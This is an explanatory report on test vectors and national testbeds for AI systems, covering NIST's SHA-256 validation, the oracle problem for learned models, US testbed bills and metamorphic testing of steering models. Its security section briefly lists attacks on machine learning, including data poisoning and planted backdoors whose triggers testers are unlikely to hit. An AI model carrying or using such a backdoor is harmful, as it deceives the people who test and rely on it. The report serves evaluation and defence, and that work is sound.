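# Test vectors and national testbeds for assessing the security and reliability of AI systems

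## What are test vectors and testbeds, and why would anyone want them for AI?

A test vector is a prepared input for a program or device, together with the correct output or a rule for judging the output. A testbed is a facility or software environment where people can test systems rigorously under controlled conditions and repeat the tests later. Both come from older branches of engineering, and US legislators and agencies now want them for artificial intelligence. The Department of Energy has a testbed where users can upload a model and attack it, ExecutiveGov reported. A grid operator that buys an AI system has little evidence beyond the seller's claims that the system works and can withstand an attack, and a shared test would be better evidence. But test vectors are hard to write for AI, because a system gets most of its behaviour from training on data and hardly anyone can specify what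 it should do in enough detail to check its outputs.

### Cryptography, where test vectors work

A hash function turns a message of almost any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a US federal standard that software everywhere uses to check that files have arrived unaltered, produces digests of 256 bits. Anyone who writes a SHA-256 program can try it on the three letters "abc". In hexadecimal notation the right digest is

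BA7816BF 8F01CFEA 414140DE 5DAE2223 B00361A3 96177A9C B410FF61 F20015AD

and a program that gets even one digit different is wrong. This is a known-answer test. The digest appears in NIST's *NSRL Test Data*, a page from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, for people who want an informal check of their software.

The page has two longer messages for SHA-256, which splits its input into blocks of 512 bits and adds at least 65 bits of padding at the end. "abc" fits into one block. The second message has 56 letters, or 448 bits, so the padding brings it to at least 513 bits and the program has to start another block. The third is the letter "a" repeated a million times, which fills more than 15,000 blocks. These two messages will probably reveal any mistake in how a program handles the padding or moves from one block to the next.

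Three answers are still only three answers, and a program that merely stored them would pass. For implementations that federal agencies are to rely on, NIST runs a stricter and largely automatic procedure. Celi (2021), in *Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol (ACVP)*, a set of NIST slides, described it in four steps:

1. The vendor's side registers with NIST's server and declares what the implementation supports.
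2. The server generates a set of test vectors for each algorithm in the declaration.
3. The implementation processes the vectors, and the vendor's side sends the results back.
4. The server checks the results and reports which sets passed.

*ACVP Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA) JSON Specification* (Celi, 2026) describes the tests for hash functions. A sample declaration names SHA-256, every message length from 0 to 65,535 bits, and two optional tests on very long messages. The server then sends mostly random data, in lengths that make the program handle single blocks, several blocks and partly filled ones. In a second kind of test, the program hashes a starting message, builds the next message from its latest digests, and repeats this for 1,000 hashes before it reports a digest. It does this 100 times. An error in any of the 100,000 steps will almost certainly make every later digest wrong. The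 optional tests use messages of a gigabyte or more, which the server sends as a short pattern to repeat, to catch programs whose internal counters are too small.

Celi says the whole exchange usually takes a few minutes. If everything passes, the vendor can tie the result to a named implementation on a named processor and operating system, and NIST adds it to a public list where buyers can look up the date and the algorithm details. People who ask for the same thing in AI have in mind roughly this kind of quick test, with a clear result that means the same for every vendor.

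### What makes it work

The most important requirement is a complete specification, a statement of what the system must do that is precise enough to check an output against. The federal hash standard, for example, determines every bit of the digest for every message it allows. NIST's testing protocol can therefore refer to existing specifications for both the algorithms and the exact conditions for accepting a response, instead of defining them itself (Fussell, 2024, *ACVP Protocol*).

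A complete specification also makes it easy to decide whether an output is right. Testers call whatever makes that decision the test oracle, which can be a reference answer, a rule, a person or another program. A hash function has one right output for each message, so the oracle is a trusted implementation plus a string comparison, and no one has to use judgement.

A correct SHA-256 program also gives the same digest for a given message every time, on any computer. Testers therefore need to run each message only once, and a single wrong digest shows that the program is wrong.

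Finally, knowing how the test works, or even seeing the random messages in advance, doesn't help a cheater. The only practical way to get the messages' digests is to compute SHA-256, and the test is meant to find programs that can do that for arbitrary messages. NIST can therefore be open about the test, and its *Automated Cryptographic Validation Test System Generators and Validators* is a public release of the program that makes the vectors and checks the responses. A vendor could still pass the messages to someone else's correct implementation and return those digests as its own, and no choice of messages would reveal it. The test thus depends on an honest operator, and for real validations NIST admits only accredited laboratories to its server, according to NIST's *Accessing the ACVTS*. A separate demonstration server is for practice.

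Even in this favourable case, the tests have gaps. Celi notes that they leave out the part of the standard on shortened digests, and the ordinary tests only cover messages of up to 65,536 bits, while the standard allows up to about 2<sup>64</sup>. The few hundred messages tested are also a tiny fraction of those possible. They are still convincing evidence because a hash function processes every message with the same small set of operations, so a mistake in one operation tends to produce wrong results for almost every message.

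### What an image classifier and a language model lack

A program that names the road sign in each photograph from a car's camera is built around a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that someone wrote. No specification defines which arrangements of pixels are stop signs. Instead, developers convey what they want by example, using a large set of photographs that people have labelled.

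A clear photograph usually has a single right label, so the classifier keeps that advantage, except when a picture shows two signs or a sign half covered by snow. It mostly keeps repeatability too, since the same trained model, software and hardware will normally give the same photograph the same label. It loses the protection against cheating. A developer who has the test photographs can add them to the training data, and the classifier may then label them perfectly but do no better on the road. A right answer also doesn't carry over to similar cases as it does with a hash function. A classifier can name a sign correctly at noon and misname it at dusk, and there may be no faulty line of code to find.

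A language model that summarises contracts is worse off on every count. The specification would have to say what a good summary is. "Accurate, and covering everything important" is a fair description of the aim, but two lawyers could apply it to the same summary and disagree. There are a great many good summaries of one contract, and a bad one can match a good one word for word except for a missing "not". Comparison with a reference answer, which was all the oracle had to do for SHA-256, would reject most of the good ones and might well accept the bad one. (Some tasks for language models are kinder. A sum has one answer, and a tester can run a piece of code to see whether it works.)

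Repeatability is also lost, at least when these models are run in the usual way. The software picks each next piece of text partly at random, so the same request can produce a sound summary on one run and a false one on the next. Spring and Bawa note in *AI Red Teaming*, an article from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, that AI systems often need several trials before improper behaviour appears. A single pass therefore shows only that the model can get the case right, but a tester wants to know how often it does. Test questions published on the web may also end up in the next model's training data, even if nobody intends to cheat.

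NIST attaches a validation to one implementation in one operating environment. The counterpart in AI is the system under test, which may be the model alone or the model with the software around it: the company's standing instructions, the filters on input and output, and the documents and tools the model can reach. A contract summariser and a customer-service assistant can contain the same model and fail in different ways, so a result for the bare model does not automatically apply to either.

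### Is AI so different from other software?

Spring and Bawa think the contrast between AI and ordinary software is easy to exaggerate. The US government calls this kind of work TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Spring and Bawa argue that TEVV for AI should be a branch of the TEVV that software engineers have practised for four decades. Ordinary software can kill people too. In 1986 a flaw in the software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The flaw was a race condition, an error in which operations happen in the wrong order. Such errors occur unpredictably and are hard to reproduce. A tiny change in input can also drastically change how ordinary software behaves.

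SHA-256 is an unusually tidy program compared with the software in a radiotherapy machine, so it is a poor stand-in for software in general. Spring and Bawa's appeal to Rice's theorem is also less convincing. The theorem rules out a general method for deciding, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, but engineers can still sometimes prove that a particular program meets a particular specification. The main difference between conventional software and learned components is in how fully they can be specified. Verification usually means checking a system against its specification, and validation means checking whether it serves the purpose people want it for. (By that usage, NIST's "validation" of hash functions is mostly verification.) Car brakes, Spring and Bawa's own example of safety-critical software, come with design assumptions that engineers can state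 and test. A learned component gives engineers much less to verify against, so they have to rely mostly on validation.

Before Spring and Bawa's article, the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates federal research, had distinguished AI more sharply from other software. Its *Federal Cybersecurity Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2023) says that AI systems tend to resist traditional approaches to testing, and that no one can fully test such a system for every situation it will meet. The first point is a fair summary of the trouble with the classifier and the summariser, and the council concluded from it that AI needs new testing techniques. The second is true of nearly all software. Spring and Bawa also want new tools and benchmarks, but they do not think AI differs enough from other software to justify abandoning the established method.

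### What the terms mean for AI

"Test vector" has no settled meaning in AI. The 2023 plan and its predecessor, the National Science and Technology Council's *Federal Cybersecurity Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), both have a chapter on AI and a passage on testbeds, but neither defines a test vector there. The 2023 plan mentions "threat vectors", but these are routes by which an attack can arrive. Usage is loose even in cryptography. Celi defines a test case, a test group and a test vector set, but not a test vector on its own, and the vectors that NIST's server sends out contain only the inputs because the server withholds the correct answers.

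Because the term is borrowed, anyone who uses it for AI has to define it. From here on, a test vector is a prepared test input together with either the expected output or a rule for judging the output. The rule is meant for systems like the contract summariser. A vector for a bank's assistant might consist of a customer's question and the rule that the reply must not contain anyone else's account number. Any number of replies would satisfy that rule, and a program can check whether a given reply does. It is hard to say how far such rules can replace a specification.

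A benchmark suite is a fixed collection of test inputs with a common scoring method, which people use to compare systems. In NIST's procedure, by contrast, the server makes new vectors for each session because it can easily compute the right answers itself. When people have to write or check every answer, making new vectors takes a lot of work, so the same ones tend to stay in use for a long time.

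The *TEST AI Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill (S.1633), defines a testbed as a "facility or mechanism equipped for conducting rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" to show what a tool or technology can do, how well it performs and how secure it is. The word "mechanism" makes this definition broad. A laboratory with a model power grid would qualify, and so would NIST's validation server, which is only software.

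A collection of test vectors is enough when the system under test takes an input and returns an output. But many AI systems now browse websites, edit files and operate other programs, and what they do at one step changes what they meet at the next. Testing such a system requires a testbed that supplies the websites and files, restores them to their original state between runs, records what happens and contains any damage. Testbeds can also hold data that their owners would not publish. In 2019, the National Science and Technology Council called cybersecurity testbeds essential because they let researchers experiment with actual operational data. It recommended public money for shared testbeds, partly so that small companies and universities could take part, and complained that researchers had trouble getting access. Four years later, the council made the same complaint and described the existing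 platforms as disjointed.

### Reliability and security

Reliability concerns failures in ordinary use, while security concerns failures that someone causes on purpose. Spring and Bawa cite NIST's definition of security, by which a secure system withstands unauthorised acts meant to harm it. They also give a definition of safety, which concerns whether the system can endanger life, health, property or the environment. A failure of either kind can therefore be a safety matter. The U.S. Senate bill treats reliability and security as separate things to measure, and counts a system's tendency to leak data under security.

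Reliability failures and security failures can look identical from the outside. A car might drive through a junction because its road-sign classifier mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign. That is a reliability failure if the classifier was wrong because snow covered half the sign, and a security failure if it was wrong because someone stuck a few pieces of tape on the sign in a pattern chosen to fool it.

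Reliability and security need different tests, though. Reliability depends on how often a system fails, so a tester wants inputs that resemble the ones the system will receive in use. A classifier that errs on one photograph in a hundred thousand may be reliable enough, but it would be insecure if an attacker could find such photographs at will. He needs only one input that works, which he can then use as often as he likes. Ordinary software has this problem too. Spring and Bawa mention a flaw that came to light in 2021 in NGINX, a widely used web server, where a change of a byte or so that might never appear in years of normal traffic could give an attacker control of the machine.

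NIST's random test vectors for hash functions are very good at catching mistakes, but they were not built to catch deliberately hidden errors. Suppose a dishonest programmer writes a SHA-256 program that is correct for every message except one, which only he knows. The vectors almost certainly wouldn't include that message, so the program would pass.

Learned components also give attackers more places to attack. In 2019, the National Science and Technology Council listed four kinds of attack on machine learning. An attacker can corrupt the training data so that the model gets worse, plant a hidden backdoor, craft inputs that cause wrong classifications, or work out from a finished model what was in its training data. Test vectors suit the crafted inputs best, since testers can craft similar inputs and check how the model classifies them. They can reveal a backdoor only if one of them contains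 its trigger, and the attacker will have picked a trigger that testers are unlikely to try by accident.

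## What national testbeds have been proposed?

Since 2019, American researchers, policy writers and senators have proposed several national AI testbeds. The proposals differ most in what the testing is for. Some would create shared laboratories where researchers can study attacks and defences, and others would have the government test products before it buys them. One Senate bill would use testbeds to develop measurement standards. Another would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to potentially dangerous models three weeks before their release. Each purpose calls for a different operator and different access rules, and has different consequences for a system that performs badly.

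### Laboratories for research

In June 2019, nearly 70 people from universities, companies and federal agencies met for three days in College Park, Maryland, to discuss AI and cybersecurity. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, organised the workshop. The participants began writing a report there and finished it a year later. The report is part of Vanderbilt University's *Final Report* (2020), because Vanderbilt managed the Army grant that helped people travel to the workshop.

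The participants complained that researchers had nowhere to test defences in the areas where a failure would matter most, such as self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and network intrusion detection. They wanted public money for realistic simulations and for datasets that went beyond image classification. The testbeds would be open source and widely available, and would contain simulators, which model how a system behaves, and emulators, which imitate a particular machine or program closely enough to stand in for it.

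They also wanted the testbeds to be modular, so that people from different disciplines could each work on their own part of a problem. The report gives the example of a self-driving car, whose control system takes input from an object detector, a path planner and other parts. A specialist in object detection could swap in a detector with a new defence without changing the rest of the simulated car.

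But an attack on one part also has to be studied in the whole car. For example, a test of the classifier alone would show only that it mislabels a stop sign with tape on it. In the car, the wrong label might cause a sound path planner to send the car into the junction, or it might do no harm because the car also has a map that shows the stop sign. The participants wrote that errors in perception can make an intact decision-making component misbehave, and that an analysis that ignores the constraints of the application can be too pessimistic. They therefore wanted testers to check how much the other subsystems help when one is under attack.

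The participants considered a detailed plan outside the workshop's scope and did not say who should run the testbeds or what they would cost. They asked for money to maintain the simulations and datasets as well as to create them, and said that the testbeds must evolve as technology changes. This was sensible, since a car simulated in 2019 would soon have differed from the cars on the road.

A later proposal would include people in the testbed as well. Szajnfarber and Verma made it in *The need for a socio-technical systems testbed to support characterization and evaluation*, a response to NIST's request for public advice on its duties under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Both are senior figures at the Systems Engineering Research Center, a network of 25 universities that works for the Defense Department. They argued that testers usually treat the model as the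 whole system and so miss behaviour that arises only when many people, organisations and machines interact over time. They proposed a testbed that would serve as a national resource, which researchers would use to develop safety guidelines for whole classes of systems. Federal agencies would use it as a "test range" to try out systems before buying or deploying them, or to train their operators.

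It is hard to decide how much of the world such a testbed must contain. Nobody can experiment on a social media platform with billions of users, and it is unclear how many users a smaller copy would need to behave like the original. Szajnfarber and Verma see an encouraging precedent in earthquake engineering. Engineers sometimes shake a real building joint while a computer simulates the rest of the building and feeds the resulting forces back to the joint. Similarly, biologists have guidelines on which questions they can answer with cells in a dish, which need rats and which need a clinical trial. The comparison with earthquake engineering is optimistic, though, because engineers understand fairly well how beams and columns respond to a load, and no one understands crowds well enough to simulate them in the same way. Szajnfarber and Verma acknowledge that this needs fundamental research.

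They propose starting with several prototypes because a testbed depends on its context, and one facility could hardly serve social media, drone swarms and the delivery of goods, three of their examples. They still expect some sharing because they think many problems have similar enough dynamics for one testbed to meet several needs. They may be right, but they have a stake in the proposal. Much of their submission explains why their own network, which had spent more than $35 million on research in the previous academic year, is well placed to do the work.

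### Tests before the government buys

A researcher can learn something from a testbed whatever the score, but a buyer wants to know whether a product works. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had been testing security software for the US Navy, including products that use machine learning to recognise malicious files or spot intruders. They found that no policy required vendors to show that such products were effective. Begoli, Bridges and colleagues (2021), in *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us about the Development of More Resilient AI for Cybersecurity*, proposed to fill the gap with four phases of testing, modelled on the trials of a vaccine:

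1. Experts examine the design and run small tests to judge whether the approach could work at all.
2. Testers try the tool in a controlled environment on a larger collection of harmful and harmless software. They look for side effects and for known weaknesses of AI.
3. The tool runs in something close to a working network, against a mix of threats that statistically matches the mix found outside.
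4. Customers deploy the tool under continuous monitoring, with the possibility of a recall if it stops working properly or turns out to be easy to fool.

The Oak Ridge team had already carried out versions of the first two phases. It met a few dozen companies and found that salesmanship made the technology harder to judge, which was a good reason to go on to experiments. In one Navy competition, testers ran antivirus products on 100,000 files. For another, they built a complete network with emulated users and launched hundreds of attack campaigns against it.

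The team had not yet tried the third phase, which needs an equivalent of the placebo. Begoli and colleagues suggest using honeypots, decoy computers without any defences, placed next to nearly identical computers that run the tool. Comparing the two groups would show how much the tool helps. The comparison would be less clean than in medicine, because a human intruder, unlike a virus, can choose a target and may well choose the undefended machine. The tool would then seem to have stopped attacks that it never faced. The team also proposes hiring attackers to speed up the testing. This would partly solve the problem, since the testers could tell them which machines to attack.

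In this plan the government is an "honest broker" that sets the standards, hosts the comparisons and protects the vendors' intellectual property. A national or international body would also keep a test for each class of security tool. A vendor would submit a product and receive an automatic evaluation, much as in Kaggle competitions, where the organisers keep the test data secret. Buyers could use the published results as they use food labels or insulation ratings. Because new attacks on AI keep appearing, the body would have to update its tests regularly, and it could give the retired test data to researchers.

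Recall is the weakest part of the plan, and Begoli and colleagues have doubts about it. A contract may tie customers to the vendor, and customers are reluctant to give up a tool they have paid a lot for. The rules could also discourage vendors from innovating or leave one of them with a monopoly. They suggest that market forces may be enough in most cases if buyers can see how well the tools work.

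They also concede that no vetting can protect against every exploit, because nobody has a list of all the possible exploits. But they argue that people rely every day on cryptographic algorithms that no one has proved completely secure, and that rigorous, open vetting has made these algorithms good enough against most adversaries. This is a fair answer to someone who demands certainty, but vendors keep retraining their AI tools on new data, whereas a cryptographic algorithm stays the same after vetting. A good result for one version of an AI tool may therefore not hold for the next.

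Tina Huang, then at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, proposed in *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (2022) that NIST run a testbed for all AI systems the government bought to serve the public, from simple rule-based programs to learned ones. These systems vary much more than antivirus products, which do roughly the same job and so can share a test. At the time, the Social Security Administration was using AI to find people who probably qualified for benefits, the Department of Education had a chatbot for questions about student loans, and the National Park Service was planning an AI guide for visitors.

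Under her plan, an agency that submits a system also provides information on who designed it and for what purpose, which data the developers used and where those data came from, and which groups of people the system affects. A tester who knows where the training data came from would know to check whether the system is less accurate for other groups of people. Huang mentions medical devices, approved by the Food and Drug Administration, that detected collapsed lungs very accurately at one clinical site but less accurately at a second, where the patients were different.

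Huang expected the objection that one facility cannot test so many kinds of system, and she agreed that a uniform test would not work. Instead, a team of engineers, lawyers, economists, ethicists and others would decide how to evaluate each system. The team would then write a report card covering its methods and reasons, the results, the ways the system could malfunction and advice on how to monitor it after deployment. Huang wrote that a uniform scheme might be ideal, but that the government shouldn't wait for one.

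Letting each team design its own test answers the objection, but it means that an agency can't use two report cards to decide between two chatbots, and the work grows with every system submitted. Huang also attached no consequence to a bad report card, so an agency could presumably read it and deploy the system anyway. She suggested that some experts could come from the AI Center of Excellence at the General Services Administration, whose mission was to speed up the adoption of AI in government. People with that mission may be poorly suited to telling an agency that its new system doesn't work.

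A third proposal is to use a small number of shared tests. In July 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center brought together AI researchers, security specialists, lawyers and officials. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, set out the recommendations that most of the participants supported. They found that government standards are too general for a developer to use to verify the security of a particular model, so they wanted the government to provide testbeds or make audits possible. The government could pick a small number of high-risk scenarios and build tools for vendors to test their own models for weaknesses.

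Their example was the Face Recognition Vendor Test, a voluntary NIST programme that face recognition developers can use to check their systems for bias. A similar programme for security would also let policymakers track how vulnerable products on the market are to known attacks. If vendors run the tools themselves, however, policymakers will have to rely on them to report their results honestly.

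A testbed's usefulness depends heavily on its choice of scenarios. Musser and colleagues complained that many researchers study unrealistic attacks, for example by assuming that the attacker can change individual pixels of an image. If a testbed were built around such attacks, vendors would work on the wrong problems. The results may also go out of date quickly. Some organisations update their models continuously with new data, so a weakness may appear in one version and disappear in the next, and a defence that works for one version may fail for another. Tracking vulnerability over time, as the workshop suggested, would help if vendors came back with each new version.

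### Would a public testbed repeat what companies already do?

AI companies test their own models, so participants in the Georgetown and Stanford workshop said that public money should support work that companies have too little reason to do, and should not compete with them on other work. They thought security was one area that needed this support. One participant said that a developer can add a machine learning model to a product with two lines of code, but adding defences can take hundreds.

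The White House's 2023 *National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* identifies three gaps in the testing that companies and researchers do themselves. New research often gets little testing because others have trouble replicating it. The public often has no way to evaluate private systems. And some tests, especially of very large models, cost more than any single institution will pay, so nobody runs them. The plan argues that federal testbeds could fill all three gaps. It also calls for the government to check evaluations by independent researchers and collect the good ones in a catalogue of approved tests, to reuse existing work instead of repeating it.

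Access to federal data is probably the best reason for a public testbed. The White House plan would let academics and companies work with agencies' sensitive data inside secure test environments. No company could offer this access. Cost is a weaker reason, because although institutions should share the expense of some tests, a group of companies could do that themselves.

Outside organisations also have costs when they take part in tests, and according to the plan they do so only if they see a significant benefit. The plan therefore proposes writing requirements for AI standards into government purchasing, so that vendors who want to sell to agencies have a reason to take part. It also says that tests are likely to age, and advises designers to watch for changes in software, hardware and research so that their work lasts. This is good advice, but it doesn't address who will pay for the upkeep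 ten years later.

### The TEST AI Act

Executive Order 14110 told NIST to work with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to ensure that AI testing environments were available. NIST lists mostly software and programmes as the results of this and related duties. Dioptra, which NIST released in July 2024, is a free software tool for measuring how certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance. ARIA, a programme launched two months earlier, tests AI in conditions closer to real use. President Trump has since revoked the order.

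A law would be harder to undo. The TEST AI Act, now before the U.S. Senate, would require NIST to run a pilot programme of testbeds for AI that federal agencies use. It sets out a sequence of steps:

1. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretaries of Commerce and Energy sign an agreement that gives NIST and other agencies access to the Energy Department's staff, facilities and other resources. The Secretary of Energy determines how much access they need.
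2. Within 90 days of the signing, the Secretary of Commerce sets up a working group of at most ten people from the two departments, NIST, companies and universities. Citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran may not join.
3. Within a year of its creation, the working group writes a strategy for developing measurement standards, which the Commerce Department publishes.
4. Within two years of enactment, NIST and the Energy Department develop testbeds that follow the strategy.
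5. Within 180 days of completing the first demonstration, NIST reports to Congress and recommends what to do next.

If everyone uses all the time this timetable allows, the strategy will arrive 635 days after enactment, leaving NIST 95 days to develop the testbeds. To meet the deadline comfortably, NIST would have to start building them before it knew what the working group wanted to measure.

The working group must propose standards for eight properties, including reliability, security, privacy, bias in the data and the range of uses for which a system is suitable. AI has too many uses to cover at once, so the bill has the group's ten members choose which applications or systems the standards should cover first. The bill also provides for repeated rounds of testing and revision, with people from government, industry and universities reviewing the results, which should help keep the standards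 current.

The pilot in this bill would examine whether testbeds are a feasible and advisable way to develop measurement standards. Agencies would not have to drop systems that did badly in a test, and vendors would not receive certificates for good results. The bill would not give vendors or outside researchers a right to use the testbeds, although NIST could hire experts from industry and universities.

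The sponsors had described an earlier version of the bill in broader terms. A summary from Senator Luján's office, *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*, refers to improving commercial as well as federal AI and to classified testbeds where necessary. According to the summary, the Energy Department should take part because its national laboratories give it the strongest technical expertise in AI of any federal agency, and because it is the only agency with enough computing power and data to build and test advanced systems. These claims support choosing the department over other agencies, but they don't show that it could keep up with the companies whose systems it would test.

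The bill also provides no funding. NIST would have to state the funding and staff it needs in its report to Congress after the first demonstration, so senators would vote on the pilot without a figure for its cost, and the agencies would have to pay for the first testbeds from their existing budgets.

The earlier version passed the Senate Commerce Committee but never got a floor vote, according to CDO Magazine (2025). Luján and four other senators from both parties introduced the current version on 7 May 2025. In 2026, Modern Action's legislation-tracking page *Contact Congress about S. 1633* still listed the bill's referral to committee as its latest action. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

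The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) includes a section on a programme to facilitate AI testbeds, in its part on voluntary standards and evaluation tools. It also provides for a joint testbed of NIST and the Energy Department to identify, test and synthesise new materials, though this would test the materials rather than AI systems.

### Access before release

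Senator Mark Warner's bill would give a national testbed a much larger role. The U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), whose text still has blanks for its number and committee, would require a company to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. That access would include the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves) and the software for running it.

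The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs, or could be modified to perform, very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health and safety. A company therefore has to test its model quite thoroughly before it knows whether it must hand the model over for testing. A new AI Risk Board at NIST would develop and periodically reassess a technical evaluation process to make the definition more precise. The board would include government officials, independent experts and people from AI companies.

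Operators of critical infrastructure, and the companies that build or maintain their computer systems, could use the testbed to find out what an unreleased model would do to those systems. An electricity company, for instance, might let the model search a copy of its control software for flaws, which the company could then repair before the model's public release. This would test the company's software as much as the model. Three weeks is a short time for this, since operators can seldom repair old industrial equipment quickly.

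The bill is more specific about cost than the TEST AI Act. The NSA would offer the testbed to outside users at a subsidised rate and recover its costs from other federal agencies. It would also have to rely, as far as practicable, on infrastructure and other resources provided under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked.

After the tests, the NSA would issue security guidance that vendors could follow or ignore. It could not stop a release, whatever the results. The penalties apply to companies that fail to give access in time. Such a company would get a warning and seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. If it did not comply, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the NSA's guidance. The bill sets no deadline for the guidance, so the size of a fine could depend partly on how fast the NSA works.

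Independent researchers could also work in the testbed, but the NSA would limit what they publish where necessary to protect classified information or the companies' secrets. The participants in the 2019 workshop wanted testbeds that were open to everyone and results that others could reproduce, which would hardly be possible with an unreleased model inside an NSA facility.

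## How can a test be scored when correct behaviour is not fully specified?

The oracle problem is the difficulty of deciding whether a program's output is right without having the right output to compare it with. *Model Quality*, a set of lecture slides by Kaestner on testing machine learning, introduces the problem with two examples. A tester knows that a program for adding numbers should return 4 for 2 + 2, but probably doesn't know the prime factors of 15,485,863 and would need another program to find them. The slides also quote the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker, who described the problem in a 1982 paper on "non-testable" programs and pointed out that people write some programs precisely because they don't know the answer.

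For factoring there is a partial way out. The tester can multiply the factors together and see whether the product is the original number. This would expose a wrong factor, but a program that simply returned whatever number it received would pass every time. (With 15,485,863 it would even be right, because that number is prime.)

A contract summariser is harder to score than the factoring program because a good summary, unlike a prime factor, has no exact definition. Testers therefore use substitutes for the reference answer, and every substitute is sometimes wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes a miss, when a faulty output passes, from a false alarm, when a good output fails.

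### Labelled examples

The most obvious substitute is to have people label a collection of inputs with the right outputs. Developers train models on such examples, so it is tempting to treat the examples as the specification. But they fix the answer only at certain points. Kaestner's slides include a small table of house sales:

| Rooms | Crime rate | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 250,000 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 498,000 |
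| 2 | 0.03 | 211,000 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 210,000 |

Infinitely many formulas give exactly these four prices, but they give different prices for a three-room house where the crime rate is 0.02. The table doesn't show which formula is right. More sales would narrow the choice, but there would always be houses between and beyond the ones in the table. The examples also contain coincidental patterns. Among the two-room houses, for instance, prices are higher where there is more crime, which could be misread as evidence that crime raises prices.

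Labels that developers hold back for testing have the same limits. They can catch errors on the labelled inputs but leave other inputs unchecked. Wrong labels, which appear even in widely used benchmarks, also cause false alarms. A single mismatch is hard to interpret too. A model that predicts 230,000 for a house that sold for 250,000 may have made the best estimate possible without information about the kitchen. Kaestner concludes that a wrong prediction isn't necessarily a bug, so testers usually score a model across many examples.

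The total score can mislead too. If 5 people in 10,000 have cancer, a program that never reports cancer is right 99.95% of the time but finds none of the patients. Testers therefore need to know which mistakes a model makes as well as how many.

### Comparing two outputs of the same system

Testers can sometimes do without labels by running the system twice and comparing the outputs. A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the input in a known way. *DeepRoad* (2018), a study of steering software, gives the sine function as an example. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still know that the sine of −1.3 is the same number with the opposite sign. If a program returns 0.96 for 1.3 and −0.91 for −1.3, at least one answer is wrong. The check doesn't show which one, and a program that always returned twice the correct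 sine would pass.

The same idea works for a steering model that looks at a picture of a road and returns an angle. Testers show it a dry scene and then the same scene with rain added. The road hasn't moved, so the two angles should be nearly equal, and the model fails if they differ by more than a stated tolerance. In these invented results, positive angles are to the right:

| Scene | Safe angles | Dry | Rain | Difference | Tolerance 1° | Tolerance 3° | Tolerance 6° |
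|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide bend | 3° to 8° | 5° | 7° | 2° | False alarm | Correct pass | Correct pass |
| Sharp bend | 11° to 14° | 12° | 8° | 4° | Fault found | Fault found | Fault missed |
| Straight road | −1° to 1° | 0° | 9° | 9° | Fault found | Fault found | Fault found |
| Hidden turn | 9° to 12° | 1° | 1° | 0° | Fault missed | Fault missed | Fault missed |

With a tolerance of 1 degree, the model fails on the wide bend, although either angle would have kept the car in its lane. With a tolerance of 6 degrees, it passes on the sharp bend, where the car would have run wide in the rain. A tolerance of 3 degrees gives the right result for the first three scenes, but only because of the numbers chosen for them. On a narrow bridge, a change of 2 degrees might put the car into the wall, so no single tolerance would suit both the bridge and the wide bend.

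Changing the tolerance doesn't catch the error at the hidden turn, where the model goes almost straight ahead in both pictures when it should turn right. It passes because its two answers match. A model that returned zero for every picture would pass the whole test. Testers who use metamorphic relations therefore still need some labelled scenes, or some other check that the first answer was reasonable.

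### DeepTest

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to three steering models that had placed second, third and sixth in a public self-driving competition. It altered recorded road images in nine ways, including brightness changes, rotation, blurring, and fog or rain added with Adobe Photoshop.

They first considered requiring identical angles for the original and the altered picture. This would have caused many false alarms, since a car can safely follow slightly different angles, so they chose a looser rule:

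(h − a)² ≤ λ × E

Here h is the human label for the original picture, a is the model's angle for the altered picture, and E is the model's mean squared error on the original pictures. The tester picks λ, and a larger λ means a larger tolerance.

This rule compares the model's answer with a human's instead of with the model's own first answer. It therefore needs a label for every original picture, but it can catch a model that is wrong both before and after the picture is changed. The rule is metamorphic because it assumes the human's angle is still right after the change.

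The number of failures depended heavily on λ. These are the totals for the three models:

| λ | Failures in rain | Failures in fog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,133 | 9,018 |
| 5 | 741 | 4,448 |
| 10 | 63 | 2,801 |

Most errors in rain were fairly small, while many in fog were large. The models also had different weaknesses. With λ at 5, the competition's runner-up, Rambo, accounted for 4,112 of the failures in fog but only 27 of those in rain.

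Tian and colleagues reported 6,339 failures across all the alterations at that setting. They checked these by hand and judged 130, about 2%, to be false alarms. That rate is low, but the tolerance was generous. The models' angles ran from −1 to 1, with 1 representing 25 degrees, and one model had an E of 0.06. If Tian and colleagues computed E on that scale, the rule let this model differ from the human by nearly 14 degrees. The hand check covered only reported failures, so it doesn't show how many faults the rule missed.

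Among the simple alterations, they counted only those that left a model's average error close to its original level, because an alteration such as rotating a picture by 30 degrees may change the right steering angle. This filter avoids false alarms, but it would also exclude a harmless-looking alteration that badly confused the model every time.

To repair one model, Tian and colleagues retrained it with some of the foggy and rainy pictures. Its mean squared error on the remaining ones fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. But they split the pictures at random, and successive pictures from one drive look much alike, so the improvement on a new road would probably be smaller.

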